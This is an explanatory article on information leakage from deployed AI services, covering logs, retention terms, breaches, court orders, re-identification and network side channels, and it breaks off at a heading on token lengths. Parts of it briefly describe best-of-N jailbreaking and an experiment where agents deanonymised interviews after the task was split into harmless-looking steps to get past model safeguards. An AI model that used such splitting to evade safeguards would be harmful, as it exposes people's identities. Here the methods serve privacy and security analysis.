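# How deployed AI services leak information: logs, side channels, users and suppliers

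## What the boundary of an AI service is and how information crosses it

An AI service is a trained model together with the software, hardware, staff and suppliers that answer requests to it. Most people who use a large language model never run one themselves, because doing so takes specialised chips and engineers that few organisations have. Companies that have them host the models and sell access over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service. Customers see little more than the request they send, the answer they receive and the charge to their account.

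Information also crosses the edge of such a service in ways that this picture omits. Companies along the route store copies of requests. Observers can see the size and arrival time of encrypted messages. Customers share machines, so one customer's work can speed up or slow down another's. The *service boundary* separates what counts as part of the service from its surroundings, and *leakage* is information that crosses this boundary by a route, or to a party, that the service's description does not allow for. Whether something is a leak depends on that description. For example, a stored request is not a leak if the contract lets a company keep requests for thirty days to look for abuse, but it is a leak under almost any contract a customer would sign if a stranger can infer the same request from response times.

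### The path of one request

Suppose a small company sells a legal-advice assistant to employees and tenants. The company is a *deployer*, which means it builds its product on a model it rents from a *provider*, the company that runs the model and answers requests. A *router* sits between the two and passes each request to one of several providers, so the deployer can change models without rewriting its software.

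A warehouse worker dismissed during sick leave asks the assistant on her phone whether the dismissal was legal. The app saves her question in the conversation history on the phone, encrypts it and sends it to the deployer's servers.

There the deployer's software builds the *prompt*, the text that goes to the model. Her question is a small part of it. The software puts standing instructions (the *system prompt*) in front, adds the earlier turns of the conversation, and may look up passages of employment law and paste them in. The worker sees none of this. The deployer stores the conversation in its own database so that she can return to it, and its engineers probably send another copy to a monitoring tool so they can see what happened when an answer is bad. According to Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, the company's product for monitoring AI applications stores system prompts, users'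 messages, the model's answers, calls to outside tools, timings, and counts of *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

The prompt now goes to the router. OpenRouter, which runs one, states that it does not store prompts or answers unless the customer opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It does keep activity logs, which customers cannot delete. OpenRouter also explains that each provider behind the router sets its own rules on how long it keeps data, and a deployer must turn on a setting to use only providers that keep none.

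At the provider, a gateway checks the deployer's account and counts tokens for billing. The serving software then runs the worker's prompt in a batch with other customers' prompts. It may keep intermediate results in a *prefix cache*, which lets the model skip work when a later prompt begins the same way. The provider also writes a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Some features of its interface need to store further data to work.

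The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the provider streams it back through the router and the deployer to the phone. Every system that saved the question also saves the answer. By the time the worker has read it, four companies have handled her request, though she knowingly dealt with only one. Her words are stored on her phone, in the deployer's database, on the monitoring company's servers and in the provider's log, and the router may also hold a copy.

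Deployers can limit the information that providers receive and keep. DuckDuckGo's chat product passes questions to several providers, but first removes the user's IP address and other identifying metadata, so every request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. The providers also agree to delete prompts and responses immediately after replying. The provider still receives the text itself, including the name of the worker's employer if she typed it.

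People at different points on this path would draw the boundary in different places. The worker would say the service is everything behind her screen, while the deployer would say it is whatever the router and the provider sell. Zhou and colleagues count five places in such a system where parties who do not trust one another meet: between the caller and the interface, between customers who share a machine, between instructions and outside text within a single prompt, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its own suppliers. A boundary around the model alone is the simplest choice but probably the least useful. Their survey cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues in which components around the model, such as output filters, created *side channels*, which are unintended signals from which an observer can infer hidden information. Those channels voided privacy guarantees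 that held for the model on its own.

Treating the service as a unit means relying on its described interface, without looking inside, to test it, certify it, contract for it, blame it when something goes wrong, and replace it with another service that fits the same description. Zhou and colleagues give a precise version of the contract. On every input, the distribution of the service's outputs must stay within an agreed distance of the distribution that the promised model would produce, and the bill must equal the published price of the tokens actually used. An operator could meet both terms exactly and still pass every prompt to a stranger, so answers and invoices are poor evidence about leaks. It can still be reasonable to treat a leaking service as a unit if its parts interact much more strongly with each other than with the outside, a condition that Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

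### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program that a customer runs on private data from passing that data to the program's owner. He noted that if the program did its job badly, the customer could use the wrong output to claim compensation, but if it leaked the data, the customer would generally have no sign that anything had happened. Similarly, the worker can show a tribunal bad advice from the legal assistant, but she has nothing to show if somebody copied her question.

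Lampson listed seven possible leaks and sorted the channels behind them into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places that the service can write to and somebody else can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, that can also carry extra information. *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. The table pairs each of his cases with a rough counterpart in the legal assistant.

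| Lampson's case | Kind | Counterpart in the legal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The program remembers data until its owner calls | Storage | The provider's abuse-monitoring log |
| It writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | The copy on the monitoring company's servers |
| It creates a temporary file that its owner can check for | Storage | A prefix cache entry, which another customer may detect because a matching prompt runs faster |
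| It sends a message to its owner's process | Storage | A search query that the assistant sends to an outside legal database |
| It encodes data in the bill | Legitimate | The invoice, with its count of tokens |
| It locks and unlocks a shared file | Storage | A shared usage limit: heavy use by one person makes another person's request fail |
| It varies the load on the machine | Covert | Response times, and the size and timing of network traffic |

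Even a bill can leak information. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could still carry a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating the leak would take much stronger measures. Language-model services charge by the token, so their invoices vary with the length of what people asked and what they received. The assistant's answer is also a legitimate channel. The worker is entitled to the answer, but it can contain material she is not entitled to, such as the deployer's private instructions.

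In 1973, Lampson wanted to keep the customer's data from the owner of the service. In the ordinary commercial arrangement today, the provider receives the prompt openly, so the customer gives up confinement in Lampson's sense by sending it. The same three kinds of channel still matter because they can also carry the data to other customers, to eavesdroppers and to suppliers the customer never chose.

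Current practice falls far short of his remedies. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and any provider that keeps a log violates this rule. If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. In the legal assistant, the deployer's software calls the router, and the router calls the provider. Nobody confines the router or the provider, so the worker is trusting all three companies, whether or not she knows they exist.

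Lampson proposed *masking* for legitimate and covert channels, in which the caller, rather than the service, decides what goes into the channel. A bill is masked if the customer can compute it in advance from published prices. Per-token pricing comes close to this for visible text, but it fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the customer cannot count. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that these often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

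Masking a covert channel means making the program's timing and load follow a pattern fixed beforehand, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless work. Lampson conceded that this could be very inefficient and suggested accepting some leakage and capping its rate instead. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a designer can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably, according to a summary in Purdue University lecture notes. One approach is to give each user a virtual clock that depends only on that user's own activity, but Lipner doubted that it could work because users can also sense time outside the system.

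### Noninterference

Lampson's argument rests on a list of channels, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) instead defined what it would mean for no information to get through by any channel.

Their definition needs two ingredients. Let $w$ be a sequence of events, each one a command from a particular user, and let $\mathrm{out}(w,u)$ be what user $u$ sees after the system has processed $w$. For a group of users $G$, let $\mathrm{purge}(w,G)$ be the same sequence with every command from a member of $G$ deleted. (The word "purge" comes from a restatement by Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*.) Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user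 $u$ in $G'$,

$$\mathrm{out}(w,u) = \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{purge}(w,G),u).$$

The equation means that nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Suppose the warehouse worker asks two questions and, between them, a tenant asks about a deposit. The worker does not interfere with the tenant if the tenant's screen would show exactly the same thing when the day was rerun without the worker's questions, and if this holds for every possible sequence of questions. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so for an AI service the two sides of the equation have to be probability distributions rather than single outputs.

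Whether a system passes depends heavily on what $\mathrm{out}$ includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that this function covers all the information the system gives to its users, and they set aside whatever users learn outside the system. The legal assistant may well pass if an analyst counts only the text of its answers, but it may fail once the analyst adds the time at which each word arrives, because the worker's requests run on the same machines as the tenant's. Choosing the outputs is therefore in effect choosing the boundary. The definition also covers systems with manual parts, so an employee who reads logs can count as one more user with a view of the machine.

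Real policies often allow information to flow by only one route. Rushby uses the example of an encryption controller, where messages may pass from the private side to the public network through the encryption device, and their headers through a bypass, but by no other path. Similarly, DuckDuckGo's arrangement allows the user's request to reach the provider only through the step that strips the identifying metadata. Goguen and Meseguer's original method for formalising such policies was wrong. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory method, which checks everything that happens after an action to determine whether its influence was allowed.

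Full noninterference is usually too strict a requirement. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives two examples. An election has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password. The legal assistant's invoices likewise have to depend on how much people used it, and its answers have to depend on the deployer's instructions. Since some information will leak, it is useful to know how much.

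### Measuring a leak in bits

One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For a secret $S$ that takes each value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the Shannon entropy

$$H(S)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{1}{p(s)}$$

measures an observer's uncertainty before seeing anything. Write $H(S\mid O)$ for the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees some signal $O$. The leakage is the difference, which information theorists call the mutual information:

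$$I(S;O)=H(S)-H(S\mid O).$$

Suppose the legal assistant handles sixteen kinds of case, all equally common, and the secret is which kind the worker has. Somebody on the same wireless network cannot read the encrypted answer but can see roughly how long it is. Answers fall into four length bands, with four kinds of case in each. Before seeing the length, the observer has $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, four possibilities remain, which is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the length has leaked $4 - 2 = 2$ bits.

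Smith argued that mutual information can badly misstate the risk that somebody will guess a secret in one try. In a version of his example, the secret is a 16-bit number, with all 65,536 values equally likely. One program prints the number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the last three binary digits. Measured by mutual information, the first program leaks less, at about 2.17 bits against 3. But an observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a 1 in 8,192 chance of guessing the remaining digits.

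Smith's alternative starts from the observer's best single guess. The *vulnerability* of a secret, $V(S)$, is the probability of its likeliest value. After an observation it becomes the average, over everything the observer might see, of the likeliest value's probability given that sight:

$$V(S\mid O)=\sum_o p(o)\,\max_s p(s\mid o).$$

Min-entropy leakage is the growth in vulnerability, expressed in bits:

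$$L(S;O)=\log_2\frac{V(S\mid O)}{V(S)}.$$

On this measure, the program that sometimes prints everything leaks about 13 bits and the other still leaks 3, so the measure correctly ranks the first as leaking more. The answer lengths again leak 2 bits, because the observer's chance of correctly guessing the worker's kind of case rises fourfold, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. Smith proved that when all values of the secret are equally likely and the system is deterministic, min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things an observer might see.

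Both measures are averages, so a low value can hide the complete exposure of some people. If asylum cases in the example produced unmistakably long answers and the other fifteen kinds all looked alike, the mutual information would be only about 0.34 bits and the min-entropy leakage 1 bit, both smaller than before. Yet an observer could identify every asylum case from the length of its answer. Smith also acknowledged that a single number struggles to capture a range of complex threats. It matters, for instance, whether the attacker gets several guesses, or whether a wrong guess sets off an alarm.

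### How small leaks add up

Most people ask a legal assistant several questions. A dismissal dispute runs for weeks, and observations of the same secret accumulate during that time. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left out a closely related problem, in which someone infers forbidden information from pieces that are each permitted.

There is a simple floor on how quickly the pieces can add up. If each answer leaks at most $\ell$ bits on average, then extracting a secret of $H(S)$ bits takes at least

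$$T \ge \frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

requests, as *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) derives for attackers who question a company's assistant. At 0.05 bits per answer, the 4-bit secret of the worker's case needs at least 80 answers. This is a minimum. The true number may be far higher, or the attacker may never get there, because leaks can overlap.

In the running example, if every answer in the worker's case falls into the same band of length, the observations overlap completely, so the tenth adds nothing to the first and the total stays at 2 bits. Suppose the observer also measures the pause before the first word, which separates the four kinds of case within each band and leaks 2 bits on its own. Together the two signals leak 4 bits and identify the case exactly. An auditor who tested each channel separately would report two modest leaks and could miss that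 they identify the case when combined.

Smith found a similar problem with repeated questions. Suppose an attacker can get yes-or-no answers about the sixteen kinds of case. Asking whether a case is one particular kind leaks 1 bit of min-entropy, and so does asking whether it is in the first half of the list. But after four questions about individual kinds, the attacker can distinguish only five situations and has a 5 in 16 chance of naming the case, while four well-chosen halving questions always identify it. A limit on leakage per request therefore does not determine how much an attacker can learn over many requests.

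Random variation in a signal limits what an attacker learns from one observation, but repeated observations can overcome it. Suppose a signal distinguishes two equally likely kinds of case and is right 60 percent of the time. One observation carries about 0.03 bits, but an attacker who goes with the majority of 101 independent observations of the same case is right about 98 percent of the time.

*Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks* (Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, 2011) calculates how well an attacker can guess a secret as observations accumulate. It puts two secrets in the same class if they produce exactly the same distribution of observations, since no number of observations could tell them apart. With $K$ classes among $N$ equally likely secrets, the attacker's chance of guessing right approaches $K/N$ exponentially fast in the number of observations. If the sixteen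 kinds of case fall into four classes, the chance never exceeds 1 in 4. If each kind has even a slightly different distribution of answer lengths, there are sixteen classes and the chance approaches certainty. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) extends the exponential result to a wide family of measures, including mutual information and min-entropy leakage.

Adding random delays or random padding slows an attacker down, while making two cases look exactly alike protects the deployer permanently. How long the random methods delay the attacker depends on how often the secret recurs. Both results assume independent observations of a secret that does not change, and an attacker trying to learn about one worker's dispute gets no new observations after the dispute ends. The deployer's own instructions are more exposed because they sit at the front of every prompt from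 every user. An attacker can keep collecting observations of them until the deployer changes the instructions.

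## What logs record, where they go and who reads them

Somebody who opens a log reads the worker's question exactly as she typed it, while an eavesdropper who works from message lengths has to piece a secret together over many observations. Logs are the plainest of Lampson's storage channels. Companies keep most of them for good reasons, so it is useful to know how many copies a request leaves, how long they last and who can open them.

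### The copies one request leaves

The worker knows about one copy, the conversation history in her app. It holds her questions, the answers and any files she attached, normally until she deletes them. The deployer's engineers can usually read it in their database. If she had used an account her employer paid for, the employer might have read it too. Business versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services can give administrators access to chats and files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting. Some deployers store the history with the provider instead of in their own database. OpenAI then keeps the conversations until the deployer deletes them. Anthropic does not automatically delete transcripts from its hosted agents either, according to its *API and data retention*.

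A debugging trace is a step-by-step record of how the software handled one request, and it usually holds more than the history does. Besides the prompts, answers and tool calls, it can include errors and the passages of employment law that the software looked up. Engineers want this detail because a bad answer may come from a passage the worker never saw. The deployer chooses how long to keep traces from the options its monitoring company offers, and staff at both companies may be able to read them. Monitoring tools can also copy parts of a trace into alerts and bug reports, and deleting the original trace does not delete those copies.

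The provider's abuse-monitoring copy contains the prompt and the answer, often with scores from classifiers, which are programs that rate text for signs of misuse. Software does most of the reading. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, for the company's most capable models, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after a classifier flags it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

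Usage and billing records hold the account, the time, the model and the token counts, but not the text. Companies tend to keep them for years because their accountants need them. OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as "system data", which it may store outside the region a customer has chosen for its content. Anthropic keeps an activity feed for business customers for six years. These records can still be revealing. If an employer's billing report shows that one employee's account sent forty requests to a legal assistant in a week, her manager can guess that something is wrong.

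Engineers also set aside real requests to test new versions of their software, because invented requests rarely resemble what people type. These samples are often stored outside the logging system, so its deletion schedule may not cover them, and anyone with access to the test files can read them. Feedback creates another copy, and Anthropic keeps the data associated with a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. Companies that use logs to train later models need still more copies.

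### Retention terms

The table compares the three largest American providers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives its consumer terms, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives its business terms. Google's business terms come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and related pages. For OpenAI and Google, the table uses the consumer terms they published in 2025.

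| Provider | Consumers | Businesses that build on the models | What can stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days (2025 terms) | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs; at least 30 days for answers that its Responses interface saves by default | Anything the law requires, or that OpenAI needs to protect its services or other people |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for chats the user allows for training | Up to 30 days | Flagged conversations for up to 2 years and their classifier scores for up to 7 |
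| Google Cloud | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns activity off (2025 terms) | Up to 90 days for prompts that Google logs to monitor abuse | Consumer chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years (2025 terms) |

At Anthropic, a classifier's decision affects how long a conversation can be kept more than the choice of plan does. If a worker asks how to get into her manager's email to prove why she lost her job, the classifier may flag the conversation, and Anthropic can then keep it for up to two years instead of 30 days. The flag may be a mistake, but she has no obvious way to find out about it.

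Large customers generally get shorter retention than small ones. Google exempts customers that have signed a master agreement from this prompt logging. Customers on its standard terms are subject to it, but they can request an opt-out through Google Cloud. OpenAI lets approved customers remove their content from abuse logs, and Anthropic also reviews each request for special terms. A small company that sells legal advice may not qualify for these exceptions, even though its users type in some of the most sensitive text a provider will see.

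### Zero data retention and its exceptions

*Zero data retention* is a provider's promise not to store a request or its answer after processing. Under Anthropic's definition, the company does not store this data "at rest" after sending the answer, except where it needs to do so to comply with the law or combat misuse. The promise covers only certain content and features, and a deployer can easily use others that it doesn't cover.

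Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from code execution for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. If a deployer with zero data retention uploads the worker's dismissal letter through the file feature, Anthropic stores the letter until the deployer deletes it. Google Cloud customers must take separate steps in several areas to reach zero retention. The deployer's agreement with Anthropic also does not cover sessions in which one of its developers signs in to Anthropic's coding tool with a personal account.

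Other exceptions concern material derived from the text. Anthropic still keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention. It can also keep templates for structured answers for up to 24 hours after they were last used, and it warns health-care customers not to put patient information in them. OpenAI may keep encrypted prefix cache entries on its machines for up to 24 hours. Under any arrangement, OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because it must legally report such material.

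A promise of zero data retention binds only the company that makes it, so it doesn't cover the deployer's database, the monitoring company's traces or an outside search tool that the assistant calls. A provider can also fail to keep the promise. OpenRouter sends requests to addresses called endpoints. After researchers caught attackers stealing prompts from three providers, it removed 125 of them from its list of endpoints eligible for zero data retention, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

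In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger exception when it began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers whose existing agreements promised none. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, among these models. Customers could keep zero data retention only on older models, and many in regulated industries objected.

Both companies have since offered compromises. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across them, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic announced a similar scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, with alerts going to the customer's own staff. Until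 the scheme is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention.

As The Stack pointed out, customers in Anthropic's scheme still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. "Zero retention" in these arrangements means that the provider keeps no data. The log is still kept in the customer's cloud account, and the customer is responsible for protecting it and may have to produce it in court. The alerts also carry a very small amount of information out. For instance, with eight categories and four levels of severity, one alert conveys at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits.

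### Open storage and leaked credentials

Many exposures need no skilled attacker, because somebody has left the storage open. 302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million of its files in a publicly accessible storage bucket on Microsoft's cloud. The files came to 22.72 terabytes, mostly images, video and audio. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that more than 144,000 were chat logs, each with the user's prompts, the answers, the model, the times and the token costs. Some users had typed in their dates of birth and home addresses.

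Several of those logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. The manufacturer's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai and had no reason to check how it stored files. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded it, but that does not rule it out.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made a similar mistake in January 2025, just as its chatbot became popular worldwide. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could have changed the data as well as read it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

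Small companies that build apps on other companies' models make the same errors. An independent researcher found 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, 404 Media reported. The app's developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service for storing app data. The researcher then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. This suggests that the mistake is common, though a sample chosen by one researcher cannot give a rate for all apps. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that Bondu, which makes AI toys, left more than 50,000 children's chat logs on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could open.

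Private storage can still leak if someone publishes a credential for it. On November 21, 2026, Together AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that an intruder had obtained a subset of customers' prompts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it happened. Together AI had collected prompts to three models, mainly on four days in June and July, to test its software, and had stored them in a private repository. While working on a separate public project, one of its AI coding agents committed a credential for that repository to the public code. An automated scan detected the mistake and the company reversed it, but the intruder had already found the credential and downloaded the prompts.

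The intruder then searched the prompts for passwords and keys to other services and tried them. Five of these credentials were *canaries*, unique secrets whose use proves that someone has read the place where they were planted. Dragos, a security company, had sent them to AI services as part of an experiment. Together AI has not established whether the intruder also found genuine credentials. People paste working keys into prompts when they ask for help with code, so a stolen log can endanger systems unrelated to AI.

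Together AI's response included checking proposed code changes for credentials and moving to credentials that expire quickly or give access to only part of its systems, so a thief can do less with a stolen one. It also made zero data retention the default for new accounts, which would leave less to steal, but only if the setting also covers the test samples.

### Court orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper's lawyers wanted users' logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and developers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

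For more than four months, a court required OpenAI to keep copies of chats that users had deleted. The requirement to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the ones it had already saved.

In a second dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. OpenAI replied that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and asked to hand over only the relevant ones. In December Wang declined to change the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on January 5, 2026. Stein distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. A protective order restricts who on the plaintiffs' side may read the conversations and what they may do with them.

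These orders show that a 30-day limit doesn't guarantee that text will be gone after 30 days, because a court can suspend deletion. The orders didn't affect customers with zero data retention, since there was no stored text to preserve. The exemption probably protected them better than any contractual promise of confidentiality.

But much of the chat evidence in court comes from users' own devices rather than from an AI company. Tech Times UK reports that this was true in many of the dozen recent proceedings in which The Washington Post found chatbot logs in public court records. If the worker sues her employer, its lawyers may ask for the history on her phone, and no agreement between the deployer and the provider will protect her from that request. In a DuckDuckGo survey, 75 percent of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that law enforcement can subpoena such conversations.

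### Shared links

People also publish their own logs without meaning to. In 2025 ChatGPT let users create a link to a conversation and tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. In July Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them about mental health and family trouble. OpenAI removed the option within days. Users had technically consented, but many seem to have thought they were sending a link to a friend. In August Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose users saw no such warning when they clicked the share button.

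The problem came back in July 2026 with Claude. Users on Reddit showed how to find shared conversations through Google, and at least 200 turned up, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) reports that they contained résumés, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to other software. Whether this counts as leakage depends on how the company described the feature. A link that works for anybody who has it is technically public, but a person who sends it to one colleague expects a much smaller audience. Removing a page from search results does not delete copies that others have already made.

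### The case for keeping logs

The best argument for keeping logs despite these exposures is that some kinds of abuse do not show up in any single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless question, and the pattern appears only when software can compare them. Attackers running espionage or extortion campaigns may also spread their work across many sessions and accounts. Monitoring over time also protects customers, because a thief who uses a stolen account looks like the legitimate owner until somebody compares the new traffic with the old.

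Logs are just as useful for diagnosing ordinary faults. Language models pick words partly at random and deployers change their prompts often, so an engineer who hears that the assistant gave bad advice last Tuesday usually cannot reproduce it. Without the trace, the engineer cannot tell whether the model misread the law or the software looked up the wrong passage. Logs can also help the worker. If she missed a deadline because the assistant gave her the wrong date, the deployer's log is better evidence of the answer she received than a screenshot, which the deployer could dispute.

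Companies also need records after a breach. Together AI has been going through the stolen prompts to work out which customers to warn. A company that could not tell what was in them would have to warn every customer or none. At 302.ai, it was unclear whether anyone else had downloaded the files. An access log would help to establish this, because it records who opened which file and when, without storing the text of conversations. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes records of this kind. Access records provide much of the accountability that companies want from logs, and they are far less dangerous to keep than conversations.

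Abuse detection does need the text, so much of the disagreement between customers and providers is about who should hold it. The schemes that leave logs with the customer would work well against a thief inside one customer's account. They may work less well against an attacker who spreads requests over several customers' accounts, because the provider would have to combine signals from separate stores. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its announcement how it would do this.

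### Keeping less

Deleting logs on a schedule preserves most of their value if people notice problems quickly. A deployer that handles 1,000 requests a day stores 30,000 under a 30-day limit and 730,000 under a two-year limit, so a single theft exposes about 24 times as many under the longer limit. A month is probably enough for catching best-of-N attacks and for most debugging, but it is too short for a dismissal case that reaches a tribunal a year later. The deployer could let the worker download her own record, which would preserve the evidence without keeping everyone else's records.

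Sampling gives a good picture of overall use and a poor one of particular events. Suppose a provider keeps a random 1 percent of requests and an attacker sends 300 variations of a prompt. The chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95,$$

and the chance of at least two, the minimum needed to see any repetition, is about 80 percent. But the chance that the sample includes the one variation that succeeded is still 1 percent. Keeping every request from 1 percent of accounts would show complete patterns for those accounts and nothing at all about the rest. Neither kind of sample would help the worker prove what the assistant told her, unless she happened to be in it.

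Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details. In April 2026 OpenAI released a redaction model that developers can run themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). An engineer can usually find a fault in a redacted trace, since the assistant's mistake about sick leave does not depend on the worker's name. Redaction hinders an abuse investigator more, because a phone number that appears in fifty accounts may be what connects them. Replacing a number with the same invented code wherever it appears keeps the connection, but it also links one person's conversations, which makes that person easier to recognise.

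Aggregate analysis shows analysts only groups of similar conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that does this. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small, and a model describes each remaining group. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Anthropic's safety staff also used it to find networks of accounts that were producing spam. Banning those accounts requires tracing a group back to its members, so the company still needs the underlying records for a while.

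### Tracing redacted conversations back to people

A redacted conversation can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a warehouse worker asks an AI service for legal advice after losing her job during sick leave last month. If the country has a million warehouse workers, one in 10,000 of them lost a job this way last month, and one in 100 lives in her town, then about one person fits both facts, assuming they are independent. A filter that removed her name and her employer's would probably leave the job, the illness and the month, because the legal advice makes no sense without them.

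In 2006, the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people with her surname. No single search identified her, but all her searches carried the same number, so the reporters could read them together.

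Xin, Mireshghallah, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much information redaction tools hide. They assumed an attacker who already knows a few harmless facts about a person and uses them to find the matching redacted record, then measured how much else the record revealed. A commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical descriptions. Those descriptions came from exam questions, so they are denser in detail than most chats. The figure measures how much information could be inferred rather than how many people could be identified by name. A method with mathematical privacy guarantees protected more information but made the text much less useful.

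The most direct evidence comes from real conversations with an AI. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with identifying information removed, in which its AI asked professionals about their work. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li took 24 of the interviews with scientists and asked widely available AI agents to search the web for the research described in each. The agents linked six interviews to specific published works, which in some cases pointed to a single person. The rate for ordinary users is probably lower, because scientists publish what they work on and are therefore unusually easy to identify this way. The attack took only a few plain-language prompts, and the models' safeguards did not stop it when Li split the task into steps that looked harmless.

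This matters for the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case, which are protected by OpenAI's removal of identifying details and by the court's limits on who may read them. If an agent can cheaply re-identify even a small share of users, those users depend mostly on the court's limits.

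## What encrypted traffic reveals to someone watching the network

Someone watching the network can record when each encrypted message passes, how large it is and which way it is going, without access to any company's stored logs. If the worker types her question on a café's wireless network, a stranger on that network can do this, although encryption hides the text of her question and its answer. Her internet provider can do the same, and so can anyone who has broken into a router between her phone and the deployer.

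Websites and apps normally encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS. It scrambles the text of a message but keeps its length, apart from a roughly constant number of extra bytes $C$:

$$\text{encrypted size}=\text{original size}+C.$$

An observer can subtract $C$ to find the message's length without decrypting anything. TLS does not hide timing either, because it transmits each message as soon as the service sends it.

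Most AI services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so that people can start reading before the answer is finished. If the legal assistant sent its whole answer at once, the observer would learn only the answer's length and how long the model took. Streaming a 400-token answer can reveal the sizes of 400 messages and the 399 time gaps between them, which together can carry far more than the 2 bits that total length leaked in the earlier example.

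### Token lengths

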